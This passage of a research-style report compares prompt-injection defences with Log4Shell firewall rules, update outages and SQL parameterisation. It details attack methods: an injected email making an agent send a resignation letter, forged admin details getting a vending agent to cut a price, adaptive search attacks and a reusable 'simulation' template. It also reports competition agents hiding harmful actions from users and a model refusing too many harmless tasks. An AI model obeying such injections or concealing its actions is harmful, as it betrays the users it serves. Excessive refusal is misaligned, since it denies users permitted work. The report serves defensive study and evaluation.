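| 14 December | A second flaw becomes public, because the first fix was incomplete |
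| 18 December | A third flaw becomes public |

Attackers began trying to exploit the Log4j vulnerability (CVE-2021-44228) nine minutes after it was disclosed, and Cloudflare took about a day to add firewall rules against it. The rules were in place by 10 December 2021, and Cloudflare was soon extending them to customers on its free plan (Graham-Cumming, *Actual CVE-2021-44228 payloads captured in the wild*, Cloudflare, 2021). The firewall blocked an average of 5,483 requests a minute on 10 December and 27,439 on 12 December. Many of these were probably scans, some of them by researchers, so the figures are a poor measure of how many break-ins the firewall prevented.

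The first rules matched the plain form of the malicious expression, which worked initially because attackers were sending it unaltered. But Log4j expressions can be nested. Some convert a letter to lower case and others supply a default value when a lookup finds nothing, so an attacker can build the blocked word from pieces that a simple rule doesn't match. Graham-Cumming and Martinho found that this kind of evasion was relatively rare for the first couple of days and widespread soon afterwards. It relied on a parser differential, since the simple rules compared raw text while Log4j evaluated it.

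Vendors were advised to treat any text that opens a Log4j expression as suspicious. This is much better than matching the expression's contents, because an attacker can disguise the contents but still has to open the expression. Cloudflare offered to alter the opening characters in the logs it sent to customers, since the record of a blocked attack could otherwise trigger the flaw in a customer's own logging software. Prompt injections have no such opening mark for a rule to match.

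Even a perfect firewall rule would have covered only part of the problem. Graham-Cumming and Martinho urged operators also to patch systems with no internet connection, because the text a program logs can reach it by other routes.

Repairing the software took far longer than writing the rules. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), a US government inquiry, found that the flaw became public before Apache had made an upgrade generally available. HHS, the US health department, gives 5 December as the release date of the first repaired version, but that is probably the date the fix was merged. According to Fastly's *Log4Shell attacks (CVE-2021-44228) insights*, the first version did not fully fix the flaw and a second was needed, so operators who had upgraded promptly had to upgrade again.

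Apache had no list of the products that contained Log4j, and many organisations didn't know where they were running it. One US government department spent 33,000 hours on the response. The Board expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for a decade or longer. It found that attackers had exploited the flaw less than many experts had predicted. Fast firewall rules may have helped limit the attacks, but nobody knows by how much, because the Board found no authoritative data on exploitation.

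Defenders had a better start on 3 December 2025, when the developers of React, a library for building websites, disclosed a flaw in its server-side part together with repaired versions. According to TechInformed, the flaw let an attacker run code on a server without logging in, React's team gave it the highest severity score, 10.0, and Cloudflare soon had new firewall rules in place.

Those rules could inspect only the first 128 KB of a request's body, which was all that Cloudflare's firewall held in memory, while Next.js, a popular framework built on React, accepts up to 1 MB by default (Cloudflare, 2025). An attacker could presumably have put the attack after the first 128 KB to avoid inspection, much as an injection can sit beyond the length limit of a small detector. On 5 December, two days after disclosure, Cloudflare began raising its limit to 1 MB.

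### Updates that caused outages

During that work Cloudflare broke part of its own network for 25 minutes. The customers affected accounted for about 28% of the web traffic it serves. The larger limit itself did no harm, and Cloudflare was introducing it gradually. The outage came from a side task:

1. Engineers noticed that an internal tool for testing new firewall rules couldn't handle the larger limit. Customers didn't depend on the tool, so the engineers decided to turn it off.
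2. They did this through a different system, which sends a change to every server within seconds. It feeds a kill switch, built for disabling a misbehaving rule quickly.
3. Nobody had ever used the kill switch on a rule of this type, which runs a further set of rules. The software skipped the rule as intended, then tried to read its results, which didn't exist.
4. Servers running an older version of the software answered almost every affected request with an error message.

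The bug had been in the code for many years. An earlier outage, on 18 November, lasted longer, about two hours and ten minutes according to Cloudflare (2025), and also began with an update to a defence, the company's bot-detection system. In both cases the update reached the whole network at once.

The worst accident of this kind began on 19 July 2024, when the antivirus vendor CrowdStrike sent its Windows customers a new file of detection rules for its program. The rules used 21 input values but the program supplied only 20, so it tried to read memory it wasn't allowed to read. Because the program runs in the core of the operating system, the error crashed Windows on about 8.5 million computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many computers crashed again at every restart until someone repaired them by hand. The company released new versions of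 its program in stages, but it had been sending rule files to all customers at once.

Vendors skip rollout stages because every hour of delay leaves customers exposed. Cloudflare's remedy, rolling out rules as carefully as software, gives up some of that speed. Cloudflare also planned for its systems to "fail open", meaning that if a configuration file is corrupt, the system falls back on a good setting or lets traffic through unscored. That keeps websites running, but an attacker who finds a way to trigger the fault can get past the filter.

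An operator who puts an injection detector in front of an email assistant has to make the same choice. If a bad update stops the detector, the assistant either stops reading mail or reads it unscreened. Reading unscreened mail is less dangerous when the model has some learned resistance.

### The same cycle for a model

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company updates the agent in Atlas, its web browser. An attacking model sends an injection to a simulator, which returns a full record of how the agent would reason and act. The attacker then revises the injection and tries again. This gives it an advantage over outside attackers, who can't see the agent's reasoning. In one case it wrote an email that made the agent send the user's boss a letter of resignation, when the user had only asked for an out-of-office reply.

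OpenAI uses new kinds of successful attack as training data, giving priority to those that its current agents fail to resist. It then trains a new version of the agent to ignore the injected instructions and continue with the user's task. By December 2025 it had released one such version to all Atlas users. OpenAI also uses the records of attacks to improve defenses outside the model, such as monitoring and the agent's safety instructions, and says it can put attacks observed in the wild through the same process.

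Before releasing a retrained model, a developer has to check for regressions, which are things the old version did well and the new one does badly. An antivirus vendor can do this by running a new signature on a collection of harmless files. Retraining can worsen any of a model's abilities, so the test has to cover many kinds of tasks that involve no attack.

OpenAI does not say how long any of these steps takes. It has trained every production model since GPT-5.2 partly on attacks from its automated attackers, and it released GPT-5.6 about seven months after GPT-5.2, a pace of about one version every seven weeks. A single update may take much less time, since the Atlas agent received its own, but OpenAI is unlikely to retrain a model in the day or so that Cloudflare needed for Log4Shell.

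A detector is quicker to change than the main model because it is usually small, and an operator can retrain it or add a rule without touching the main model. It can therefore cover a newly discovered injection while the developer retrains the main model, as a virtual patch covers a software flaw until the upgrade arrives. An upgrade can remove the flaw, but retraining only makes a successful injection less likely, so the detector may have to keep covering it permanently.

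How an update reaches users depends on where the model runs. A company that runs the model on its own servers can replace it for everybody at once, which Apache could not do with Log4j. A company that publishes a model's weights can release a better version, but it can't recall the copies people have downloaded or the models others have built from them, and nobody has a full list of those copies. Vulnerable open models will probably stay in use for years, as the Board predicted for Log4j.

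### GPT-Red

OpenAI's attacker for GPT-5.6 was GPT-Red, which Wallace and colleagues trained against models defending themselves. They started from GPT-5.5 and used about as much computing power as it takes to post-train a production GPT-5 model by reinforcement learning. They call this the largest documented safety training run.

The exercises come from ordinary training tasks, such as searching the web, reading a calendar or fixing a program. In each one, GPT-Red has a goal, such as making the defender send a secret key to an outside address. Automatic checks reject attacks that break the rules, for example by altering text a real attacker couldn't reach, and GPT-Red gets no reward for those. As the models learn new kinds of tasks, the same method produces attacks on those too.

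In early runs with one defender, GPT-Red often settled on a narrow class of attacks. The team therefore trained it against many defenders at once, each robust to different attacks. GPT-Red then learned to probe each model for its weaknesses, and an attack that worked on one defender didn't always work on the others. Its success rate against a defender fell when the defender learned to resist a strategy and rose when GPT-Red found another. Early in training, GPT-Red used plain orders to ignore earlier instructions, and later it imitated the defender's own reasoning.

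Defenders trained against this learning attacker became robust faster than those trained against a fixed one, and ended up more robust. In scenarios from the competition that Dziemian's team described, with GPT-5.1 as the target, GPT-Red found more working attacks than the human participants had. It also attacked a real vending machine in OpenAI's office, which an AI agent manages through Slack. After practising in a simulation, GPT-Red got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50 by forging details that made its message appear to come from a trusted administrator.

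The results for GPT-5.6, which trained on GPT-Red's attacks, come from several tests:

| Test | Result for GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red attacks it in the competition's scenarios | ASR below 4% |
| Strong attacks, and types of task, that the team kept out of training | Resisted just over 50% to 89%, depending on the set |
| Attacks by people from the 2025 competition | Resisted all, after the team corrected one grading error |
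| Imitated reasoning in a chat | Resisted 95.9%, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1 |

The second row looks much worse than the first because the team measured how often each attack worked against an earlier defender, then trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. The team also excluded one dataset from each area, and all of agentic coding, from training. GPT-5.6 resisted most of the hard attacks of a kind it hadn't trained on, which no list of known attacks could have achieved, but between a tenth and nearly half of them still succeeded.

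These are the developer's own measurements, and the figure below 4% comes from the same attacker that produced the training data. An attacker that works differently might succeed more often. However, the team tested the model without the other safeguards in OpenAI's products, and some grading errors count against it. The figure below 4% is close to the single-attempt ASR that Schneier reported for GPT-5.6 Sol, though that ASR rose steeply with repeated attempts. The human attacks were static by then, because people had written them for other models.

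GPT-5.1 is also a weak baseline for the last row. It had learned to rank instructions, but it was several versions older than GPT-5.6, which may have improved for other reasons.

### More attacks and a weaker defence

In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a larger collection of successful attacks makes a better training set. They used two published attack tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, which each train a model to write injections. They ran both tools against two small open models on 560 practice tasks and kept every injection that worked.

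It then retrained the two models on each collection in two ways. In the first, the model learned to imitate the actions it had taken when no injection was present. In the second, reinforcement learning, it was rewarded for finishing the user's task without obeying the injection. The team tested the retrained models on 40 other tasks with three attacks that the models hadn't seen, two of which could revise an injection about 250 times. The table gives the highest ASR among the three attacks. Its last column is for the team's own attack tool.

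| | RL-Hammer | PISmith | PIPETTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B: attacks collected | 4,282 | 7,132 | 8,299 |
| ASR after reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| ASR after imitation | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama-8B: attacks collected | 1,671 | 1,783 | 2,112 |
| ASR after reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| ASR after imitation | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

PISmith collected more attacks than RL-Hammer on both models, but its collection produced the weaker defence in three of the four cases. Most of the differences are small. The first comparison is 19 broken tasks against 11 out of 40, but the other three differ by only one or two tasks, and the two Llama collections are almost the same size. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* reports that the team chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already broken them on an unprotected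 Qwen3-4B, so the rates are far higher than they would be on ordinary tasks.

The team's explanation is that the tools find one trick that works and keep rewording it. Both tools encourage variety but measure it by wording. The RL-Hammer paper had already reported that its model could satisfy such a measure by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text.

To test this, He and colleagues had a language model describe how each successful injection redirects the agent. One trick is to claim that the user's task is already finished, and another is to present the attacker's order as an item in a to-do list. A statistical method then reduced thousands of descriptions to a short list of basic strategies. For any new attack, a second language model graded how well the listed strategies explained it, from 0 (a new trick) to 1 (a known one).

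If an attack tool keeps discovering new tricks, its list should explain unfamiliar attacks better and better. RL-Hammer's list levelled off at a score of about 0.20 on Qwen and 0.35 on Llama. PISmith's stopped improving after the first two of nine stages. PIPETTE, the team's own tool, uses the score as part of the reward during training:

reward for variety = success · (1 − score)

where success is 1 if the injection worked and 0 if not. A reworded version of a known trick therefore earns almost nothing extra, and neither does nonsense that is new but doesn't work. PIPETTE's list reached scores of about 0.60 and 0.77, and its collection gave the strongest defence in all four cases.

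This is good evidence that variety matters, though the collections also differed in size and in how He et al. sampled from them. Nobody has compared the grading model's scores with human judgement, and He et al. don't claim that lack of variety is the only cause. PIPETTE also had the largest of the three collections, so a large collection does no harm in itself.

A signature database full of hashes for slightly altered copies of one malicious program has the same problem, but each hash still blocks its own file, and adding more doesn't weaken the rest. Rewordings in a training set may be harmful if they crowd out other strategies. The experiment doesn't prove that, because it compared two different collections, not one collection with and without its near-duplicates.

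### What retraining cost the small models

The team also measured regressions on 97 ordinary tasks without any attack. An unprotected Llama-8B completed 40.2% of them, but only 15.5% after learning by imitation from the RL-Hammer attacks. Qwen3-4B fell from 61.9% to 49.5%. The researchers suspect that the models learned to abandon a task whenever a document contained something phrased as a command.

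PIPETTE's own retraining method avoids most of this loss. The agent learns to check, before it acts, whether the latest text tries to redirect it and whether each planned action serves the user's request. The training also rewards individual words in the agent's answer. It compares how likely each word would be if the agent were told to ignore the injection with how likely it would be if the agent were told to obey it. After this training, Qwen completed 64.9% of the ordinary tasks, three more tasks than before, and Llama completed 41.2%, one more than before.

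The retrained agents resisted almost all static attacks. The team also tested three models against an attacker that could revise its injections about 250 times. Across these models, the attacker succeeded on between 0% and 10% of the 40 tasks. The attacker was a small model, and the team expects that an attacker with a larger budget might succeed more often.

### Rules and retrained models

Retraining can generalise in a way that a signature does not. Training Qwen with PIPETTE on one set of tasks cut the average success rate of five static attacks on a different set of tasks from 33.3% to 0.5%. The first Log4Shell rules caught one form of an attack and missed the next. A rule can also generalise, such as one that flags every opened expression, but only where the attacker has to use something that harmless input rarely contains.

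In return, the developer gives up precision. A signature acts only on inputs that match it, so a mistake in its pattern can at worst block some harmless files, whereas a change to a model's weights can alter any answer, as Llama's lost abilities show. An engineer can also read a rule, see why a disguised expression passes and correct that line. Nobody can identify the weights that make a model resist imitated reasoning, so a developer has to infer from tests what the model has learned, and tests that use one kind of attack can miss weaknesses to other kinds.

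Mistakes in retraining are also harder to undo. When a firewall rule causes problems, an operator can switch it off and keep the others, provided the kill switch works. A developer whose retrained model refuses legitimate requests can go back to the previous version, but then loses the new version's other improvements, including its resistance to the new attack.

A signature keeps working when the vendor releases a new version of its engine. Learned resistance carries over less reliably to a new model because ordinary training can make injections succeed more often, as Zhang's team found when it taught an open model to follow instructions. OpenAI has had to train resistance into each model since GPT-5.2. It also has to search each new model for weaknesses that the previous version didn't have, because some attacks work on one model and fail on another.

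## How trained models hold up against attackers who adapt

The easiest way to measure how well a retrained model resists injections is to run a stored collection of them against it, much as laboratories test antivirus products against stored malware. The collection contains only attacks that somebody has already caught, so the defence may have learned from the same ones. The antivirus product in the laptop trial caught fewer threats on people's computers than its laboratory scores suggested. A stored collection also can't contain an attack that somebody has revised until it gets past the product under test.

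The gap is much wider for prompt injection. AgentDojo comes with a fixed attack, a template that presents the attacker's order as an important instruction. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested this attack on OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini with 80 pairs of a user's task and an attacker's goal, and it never worked. An attacker that revised its text after each failure succeeded on 75% of the same pairs.

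### Twelve defences against stronger attackers

Researchers, mostly from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked twelve published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. Three add wording to the prompt, three train the model, four are separate detectors, and two run a hidden check that an injection should disrupt. Ten defend against prompt injection and two against jailbreaks.

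All the attacks repeat the same loop. The attacker proposes some texts, observes how the target responds, keeps the most promising ones and revises them. The team ran this loop in four ways:

- Gradient attacks calculate from the model's internals which tokens to replace. The team used them on only one defence and considers them unreliable for language models.
- In reinforcement learning, an attacking model gets five tries per session with feedback after each, and its weights change according to how well it did.
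- In the search attack, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro writes eight new injections at a time from earlier ones, and a second model scores the results from 1 to 10. The search stops after 800 attempts on a task.
- More than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes. They could watch the agent's reasoning and actions after each attempt.

The table gives results of the search attack on AgentDojo. The last column is the median number of attempts before the first success, excluding tasks that the attacker never broke.

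| Target | Fixed attack | Search, up to 800 attempts | Median attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 70B, undefended | 35% | 100% | 14 |
| Meta-SecAlign 70B, trained from Llama | 5% | 96% | 37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, undefended | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with Prompt Guard | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with Protect AI's detector | 15% | 90% | 30 |
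| Gemini 2.5 Pro with PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 |

The trained models did badly. Meta-SecAlign's developers had reported an ASR of 2% on AgentDojo's fixed attack, but the search broke 96% of the pairs. Against StruQ, the reinforcement-learning attacker made the model print the target word in every case the team tried, usually by imitating a system message. Circuit Breakers, which trains a model to resist jailbreaks, also failed every time. Nasr and colleagues conclude that Meta-SecAlign gives essentially no protection against adaptive attackers. That conclusion is fair for an attacker with 800 attempts, but the training raised the median number of attempts from 14 to 37, which would matter to a spammer who sends each mailbox one message.

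The detectors did little better, though the test was harder than most real attacks would be. After each attempt, the attacker learned whether the detector had flagged the text and saw its confidence score, which a stranger emailing an assistant rarely sees. Still, many of the successful injections would be hard to flag under any conditions, because they contained nothing openly malicious. One presented deleting a file as a record-keeping step that company policy required, and a detector that flags such a note will also flag a lot of honest office mail.

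PIGuard was the most resistant of the four, but its strictness reduced the share of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed from 74% to 39%. Adding a detector to a trained model did help. Combining PIGuard with Meta-SecAlign lowered the attack success rate to 64% and raised the median number of attempts to 93, but that agent completed only 38% of its ordinary tasks. Nasr and colleagues still recommend detectors against unsophisticated attackers.

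People were better attackers than the search. On 29 combinations of task, model and defence that both tried, the search succeeded on 69% and the human participants collectively succeeded on all of them. The comparison favours the humans, since up to 500 people worked on each case while the search ran once. But the best single participant also did slightly better than the search, with a 75% success rate.

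The team tested only whether a well-funded attacker could break a defence, and did not try to measure how likely a break is in practice. It also left out defences in which the agent fixes its plan before reading any untrusted text, because that design prevents the attack from succeeding in most of the chosen tasks.

### A public competition

Gray Swan's public competition was a larger test, run with staff from the UK's AI Security Institute, its US counterpart and several developers. Dziemian and colleagues published the results in March 2026. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts on 13 models, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They succeeded most often against agents that call tools (4.8%), followed by agents that operate a screen (3.1%) and coding agents (2.5%).

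These rates understate how often the agents obeyed. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and hid it from the user in its answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the action in about 16% of attempts and concealed it in about half of those. Opus 4.5 concealed only 24% of its harmful actions, so its 0.5% rate corresponds to a harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts.

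In other respects the rules favoured the attacker. Participants saw the whole conversation their text would go into, knew the exact action they had to cause, and could try an attack privately before submitting it. A real attacker would first have to find out which tools an assistant has and, for example, which email he wants it to hide. Dziemian's team therefore calls its figures an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks.

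That holds for an attacker's knowledge but not for his skill. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026), GPT-Red succeeded on 84% of the scenarios against GPT-5.1 in OpenAI's copy of the competition, while people had succeeded on a small share of them. The success rate per attempt also depends on who is attacking, and many participants were beginners.

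Single-turn tests may also greatly understate the success of an attacker who can continue the conversation. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) describes tests of 15 commercial models. Attacks over several turns raised the ASR of Gemini 3 Pro from about 18% to 73% and that of GPT-5.4 from a few percent to nearly 25%, but the ASR of Amazon's Nova models fell. The methods, such as role-play and gradual escalation, are mostly those of a user trying to jailbreak a model, whereas an attacker who sends an injection by email usually gets only one turn.

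The organisers also ran 2,679 successful attacks against every model. The 44 that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, worked on Opus 4.5. So an attack that beats the best model will probably beat most others, though 44 attacks is a small sample and participants could reuse ideas from one model on another. One template, which told the model it was inside a simulation with a control panel, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models with only small changes.

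More capable models were not reliably more resistant. The correlation between ASR and scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, was weak (−0.31) and could easily be chance with so few models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on the test, but their ASRs were 8.5% and 4.8%. Models from the same developer tended to be similarly resistant, which Dziemian's team attributes to how each developer trains its models. That is plausible, but the competition did not vary any model's training, and developers keep their training methods mostly secret. An experiment that changes only the training is better evidence.

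### Training on the answer to the clean input

Nasr's team pointed out that image classifiers never became robust when trained on a fixed set of attacks, but did when the attacks were optimised during training. Chen and colleagues' SecPO applied the second approach to prompt injection and also changed what the model learns from each attack.

Their loss compares the model in training with an ideal one, which answers an injected input as the undefended model answers the clean one:

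loss = −log σ( R(good) − R(bad) ), where R(y) = β · log[ p(y | input with injection) / p₀(y | clean input) ]

As in SecAlign's loss, p is the model being trained and p₀ is the frozen, undefended copy. SecAlign gives both models the input containing the injection.

The change concentrates training on injections that work. For a given example, both losses push the weights in the same direction, with strength σ(−gap), where the gap is R(good) − R(bad). Suppose β is 0.1, as in the experiments, and an injection makes the undefended model favour the bad answer by 20 more on the log scale. At the start of training, SecAlign's gap is 0 and its strength is 0.5, while SecPO's gap is −2 and its strength is 0.88. The two losses are the same for an injection that the undefended model already ignored.

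To produce strong attacks, an attacking model writes eight injections per round for each training example, the model being trained answers them, and a judge scores how far each answer obeys the injection. After 30 rounds, or 240 attempts, the best injection is used in training. The process took 18 hours on 16 high-end processors for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Chen's team then reused the stored attacks to train the larger Qwen3.6-27B, without searching for new ones. The table compares three versions of that model.

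| | Undefended | Meta-SecAlign | SecPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, fixed attack | 26.9% | 2.2% | 0.0% |
| AgentDojo, ASR@800 under the search attack | 81.3% | 78.8% | 8.8% |
| DTaP, 1,838 stored attacks on agents | 50.8% | 45.9% | 7.6% |
| AgentDojo tasks completed without an attack | 89.7% | 87.6% | 90.7% |

On the fixed attack alone, Meta-SecAlign and SecPO look about equally good. The 8.8% is 7 broken pairs out of 80, so the true rate could be between 3.6% and 17.2%, but even the upper end is far below 78.8%. Training on strong attacks and changing the loss both contributed. In a separate test on simple instructions, training on strong attacks with the old loss lowered the attack success rate from 93.7% to 60.9%, and adding the new loss lowered it to 13.3%. These tests used different attack methods from the one used in training.

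Successful attacks on AgentDojo also cost more against SecPO, averaging $34.90 compared with $5.92 against Meta-SecAlign. That might deter a spammer selling pills but not an attacker after one executive's contracts. Chen's team has since built a cheaper version of the search that costs under $200 for all 80 pairs, even if every attempt fails.

Most of the attacks that still work resemble persuasion. The injection presents the attacker's action as a necessary step in the user's task. For example, an attacker might write in a project file that the tests will pass only if the agent writes and runs an extra program. In 75 of the 140 successful attacks on DTaP, the agent also finished the user's task, so the user might notice nothing wrong.

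The team states several limits besides SecPO's reliance on correctly labelled text. It switched off the model's reasoning in the main experiments. Adaptive tests took too many resources for the team to check how sensitive the results are to the training settings, and stronger attacks may defeat the model. The set-up has two more limits. The AgentDojo tests repeated the user's request after the untrusted text, so they did not measure the model's trained resistance on its own, although this repetition hardly helped against the search in Nasr's tests. The attackers were also all automated, whereas human attackers had succeeded in every case in that earlier study.

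Other researchers, including the PIPETTE team, are similarly careful about their results. Dziemian's team warns against reading its rates as measures of security in real use. Nasr and colleagues argue that no test can prove a defence robust, and that a test can at best show that someone tried hard to break it and failed.

### What the laboratories publish

Developers report their own results in system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models, but the measures differ. In early 2026, according to VentureBeat, Anthropic gave attack success rates for 1 to 200 attempts with and without added safeguards, OpenAI gave only benchmark scores, and Google gave only improvements over earlier models. In a later comparison, VentureBeat found that the companies still used different tests and that Meta, which publishes its models' weights, had no system card.

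The table gives newer figures. Most of those for Anthropic's models come from two reports on the Opus 5 system card, The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The last four rows come from a tracker that Gray Swan launched in late 2026, as reported in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* and Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

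| Model | Test | Attempts | Added safeguards | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 1 | Presumably off | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | Presumably off | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | Presumably off | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | Presumably off | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic's browser test | Not given | Off | 3.7% |
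| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic's browser test | Not given | On | 0 of 129 scenarios |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Gray Swan tracker | 15 | Not given | 2.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Gray Swan tracker | 15 | Not given | 2.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Gray Swan tracker | Not given | Not given | 64.7% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Gray Swan tracker | 15 | Not given | 94.3% |

OpenAI reports that GPT-Red's direct injections succeed against GPT-5.6 Sol in 0.05% of attempts. On the Gray Swan benchmark, the attack success rate against the model is 20.0% within 15 attempts. The two tests measure different things, and OpenAI had trained the model against GPT-Red.

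In the browser test, the safeguards contribute as much as the model. One scans incoming content for injections and another reviews risky actions before the agent carries them out, so an attack has to get past both safeguards and the model. With the safeguards off, the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 did better than Opus 5, with an attack success rate of 0.93%. By the rule of three, no successes in 129 scenarios is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.3% at 95% confidence.

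The Gray Swan benchmark has a more serious weakness. It contains 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios, which suggests that "15 attempts" means 15 attacks from a stored collection, not 15 revisions by somebody studying Opus 5. If so, the 2.0% is much more comparable to Meta-SecAlign's result on the fixed attack than to its result under the search. Skilled people probably revised the attacks against other models, which makes the collection far stronger than AgentDojo's template, but it is still a static test for every later model.

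A model can also get a low ASR by refusing too much. Chen's team ran stored attacks from DTaP against Opus 5 and measured an ASR of 2.2%, compared with 20.8% for GPT-5.5. But on AgentDyn, a set of 60 harmless tasks in which the agent has to act on what it reads, Opus 5 completed 42, GPT-5.5 completed 50, and the undefended Qwen model completed 43. After examining the failures, the researchers attributed much of the gap to excessive refusals.

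Claude Opus 4.6's resistance depended greatly on the setting. In Anthropic's test without added safeguards, attackers hijacked the model within 200 attempts 78.6% of the time. The email assistant that Willison wrote about ran the same model and withstood 6,000 attempts. It had explicit instructions never to reveal its secret because of an email, and the attackers had a single target.

### From 2025 to late 2026

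Average attack success rates in competitions show no improvement. Participants in Gray Swan's first large contest, in spring 2025, succeeded in 62,000 of 1.8 million attempts, or 3.4% (Gray Swan, 2025). The later competition's rate of 3.2% is practically the same, though the tasks, the models and the definition of success had all changed.

Running the same attack on successive models shows a trend more clearly. Chen's team collected results for the search attack on the same 80 AgentDojo pairs, some from Nasr's team and some from its own tests. The models are roughly in order of release.

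| Model | ASR@800 |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.3% |

Resistance stayed poor for about a year even as models became more capable, then improved sharply at one developer. The comparison between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 isn't perfect, because GPT-5.2 ran without reasoning and GPT-5.5 ran with it, and OpenAI surrounds GPT-5.5 with other defences. But SecPO achieved similar resistance on a much smaller open model by changing only its training, so training could account for most of the improvement.

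Google's models seem to have caught up since, with Gemini 4 Argon at the top of Gray Swan's tracker and Anthropic's models close behind. The open models from Nvidia and Moonshot are still easy to hijack. Anyone, including their developers, could presumably train them on SecPO's published data.

The tracker, the competition and Chen's tests come from outside the companies whose models they rank. However, staff of those companies co-wrote the competition paper, and Gray Swan does business with some of the companies. Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. The browser results for Opus 5 come only from Anthropic, and the 0.05% figure for GPT-5.6 Sol comes only from OpenAI.

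Chen's team did not run the 800-attempt search against Opus 5, so Opus 5's 2.0% can't be compared with GPT-5.5's 11.3%. Both models scored 0% on AgentDojo's fixed attack.

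## Removing the cause of an attack: parameterised queries, sender authentication and trained privilege

A trained model still obeys some injections, just as a filter still passes some attacks. Filtering helped hold back the older attacks, but database programmers, mail providers and system administrators also changed their systems so that certain attacks couldn't work, or couldn't hide where they came from, whatever the attacker wrote.

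### A query with a gap in it

Suppose a webmail site looks up messages by a name that the visitor types in. A careless programmer builds the SQL command by joining strings:

`"SELECT message FROM inbox WHERE owner = '" + name + "'"`

If the visitor types Maria, the database looks for messages whose owner is 'Maria'. If the visitor types O'Brien, the apostrophe closes the quotation early, and the database reads "Brien" as part of the command and reports an error. An attacker types the apostrophe on purpose and follows it with valid SQL, such as a condition that is true for every row. The database then returns everybody's messages.

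The parameterised form leaves a gap where the name belongs:

`SELECT message FROM inbox WHERE owner = ?`

1. The application sends this command without any name.
2. The database's parser turns it into a fixed structure, which is to fetch the messages whose owner equals one value that will arrive later.
3. The application sends the name separately, and the database puts it in the gap.
4. The database compares the name with each owner and returns the matches.

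With a parameterised query, the database parses the command before the name arrives, so nothing in the name can become part of the command. If the name contains a whole SQL command, the database searches for it as a name and finds no match. The programmer doesn't need to know what attacks look like, and the query accepts names like O'Brien, which a firewall rule that looks for stray apostrophes might block. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that this works because SQL has a grammar, which lets a parser tell code from data. A prompt has no such grammar.

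The guarantee is narrow. A gap can hold only a value, so a site that lets visitors choose which column to sort by needs another check, such as a list of permitted columns. The query above also gives Maria's messages to anyone who types her name, unless the application checks who is asking.

### Whether SQL injection is now rare

David C wrote on 8 December 2025 that SQL injection attacks had peaked around 2010 and were now rarely seen in websites, after a decade of breaches led to better defaults and practices. Two days later, MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) ranked SQL injection second, up from third the year before.

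According to MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025), the ranking covers 39,080 publicly reported flaws and scores each type by how often it occurs and how severe it is. SQL injection scores 28.72, according to a Japanese news report, @IT's *「認可の欠落」が4位に急浮上 「最も危険な脆弱性Top 25」MITREが公開* (2026). That is more than twice the score of third place but less than half that of cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants a script in a web page. The list counts flaws in products, so a flaw in an obscure plug-in counts as much as one in a program that thousands of companies use.

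The OWASP foundation ranks the main risks to web applications, drawing partly on tests of real applications. In its 2025 list, injection of all kinds fell from third to fifth place, and OWASP describes SQL injection as having low frequency and high impact. In the press release *Prompt Injection Is the New SQL Injection*, the chief executive of the security-testing company Edgescan calls SQL injection "still the number one critical web vulnerability". That claim is about its rank among severe findings, so it can be true even if few sites have the flaw.

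So David C is roughly right about websites, but programmers still make the mistake, and a single flaw can do a lot of damage. In 2023 a criminal group used an SQL injection flaw in MOVEit Transfer, a file-transfer program, to steal data from more than 2,000 organisations. In July 2025 attackers exploited another in FortiWeb, a web application firewall.

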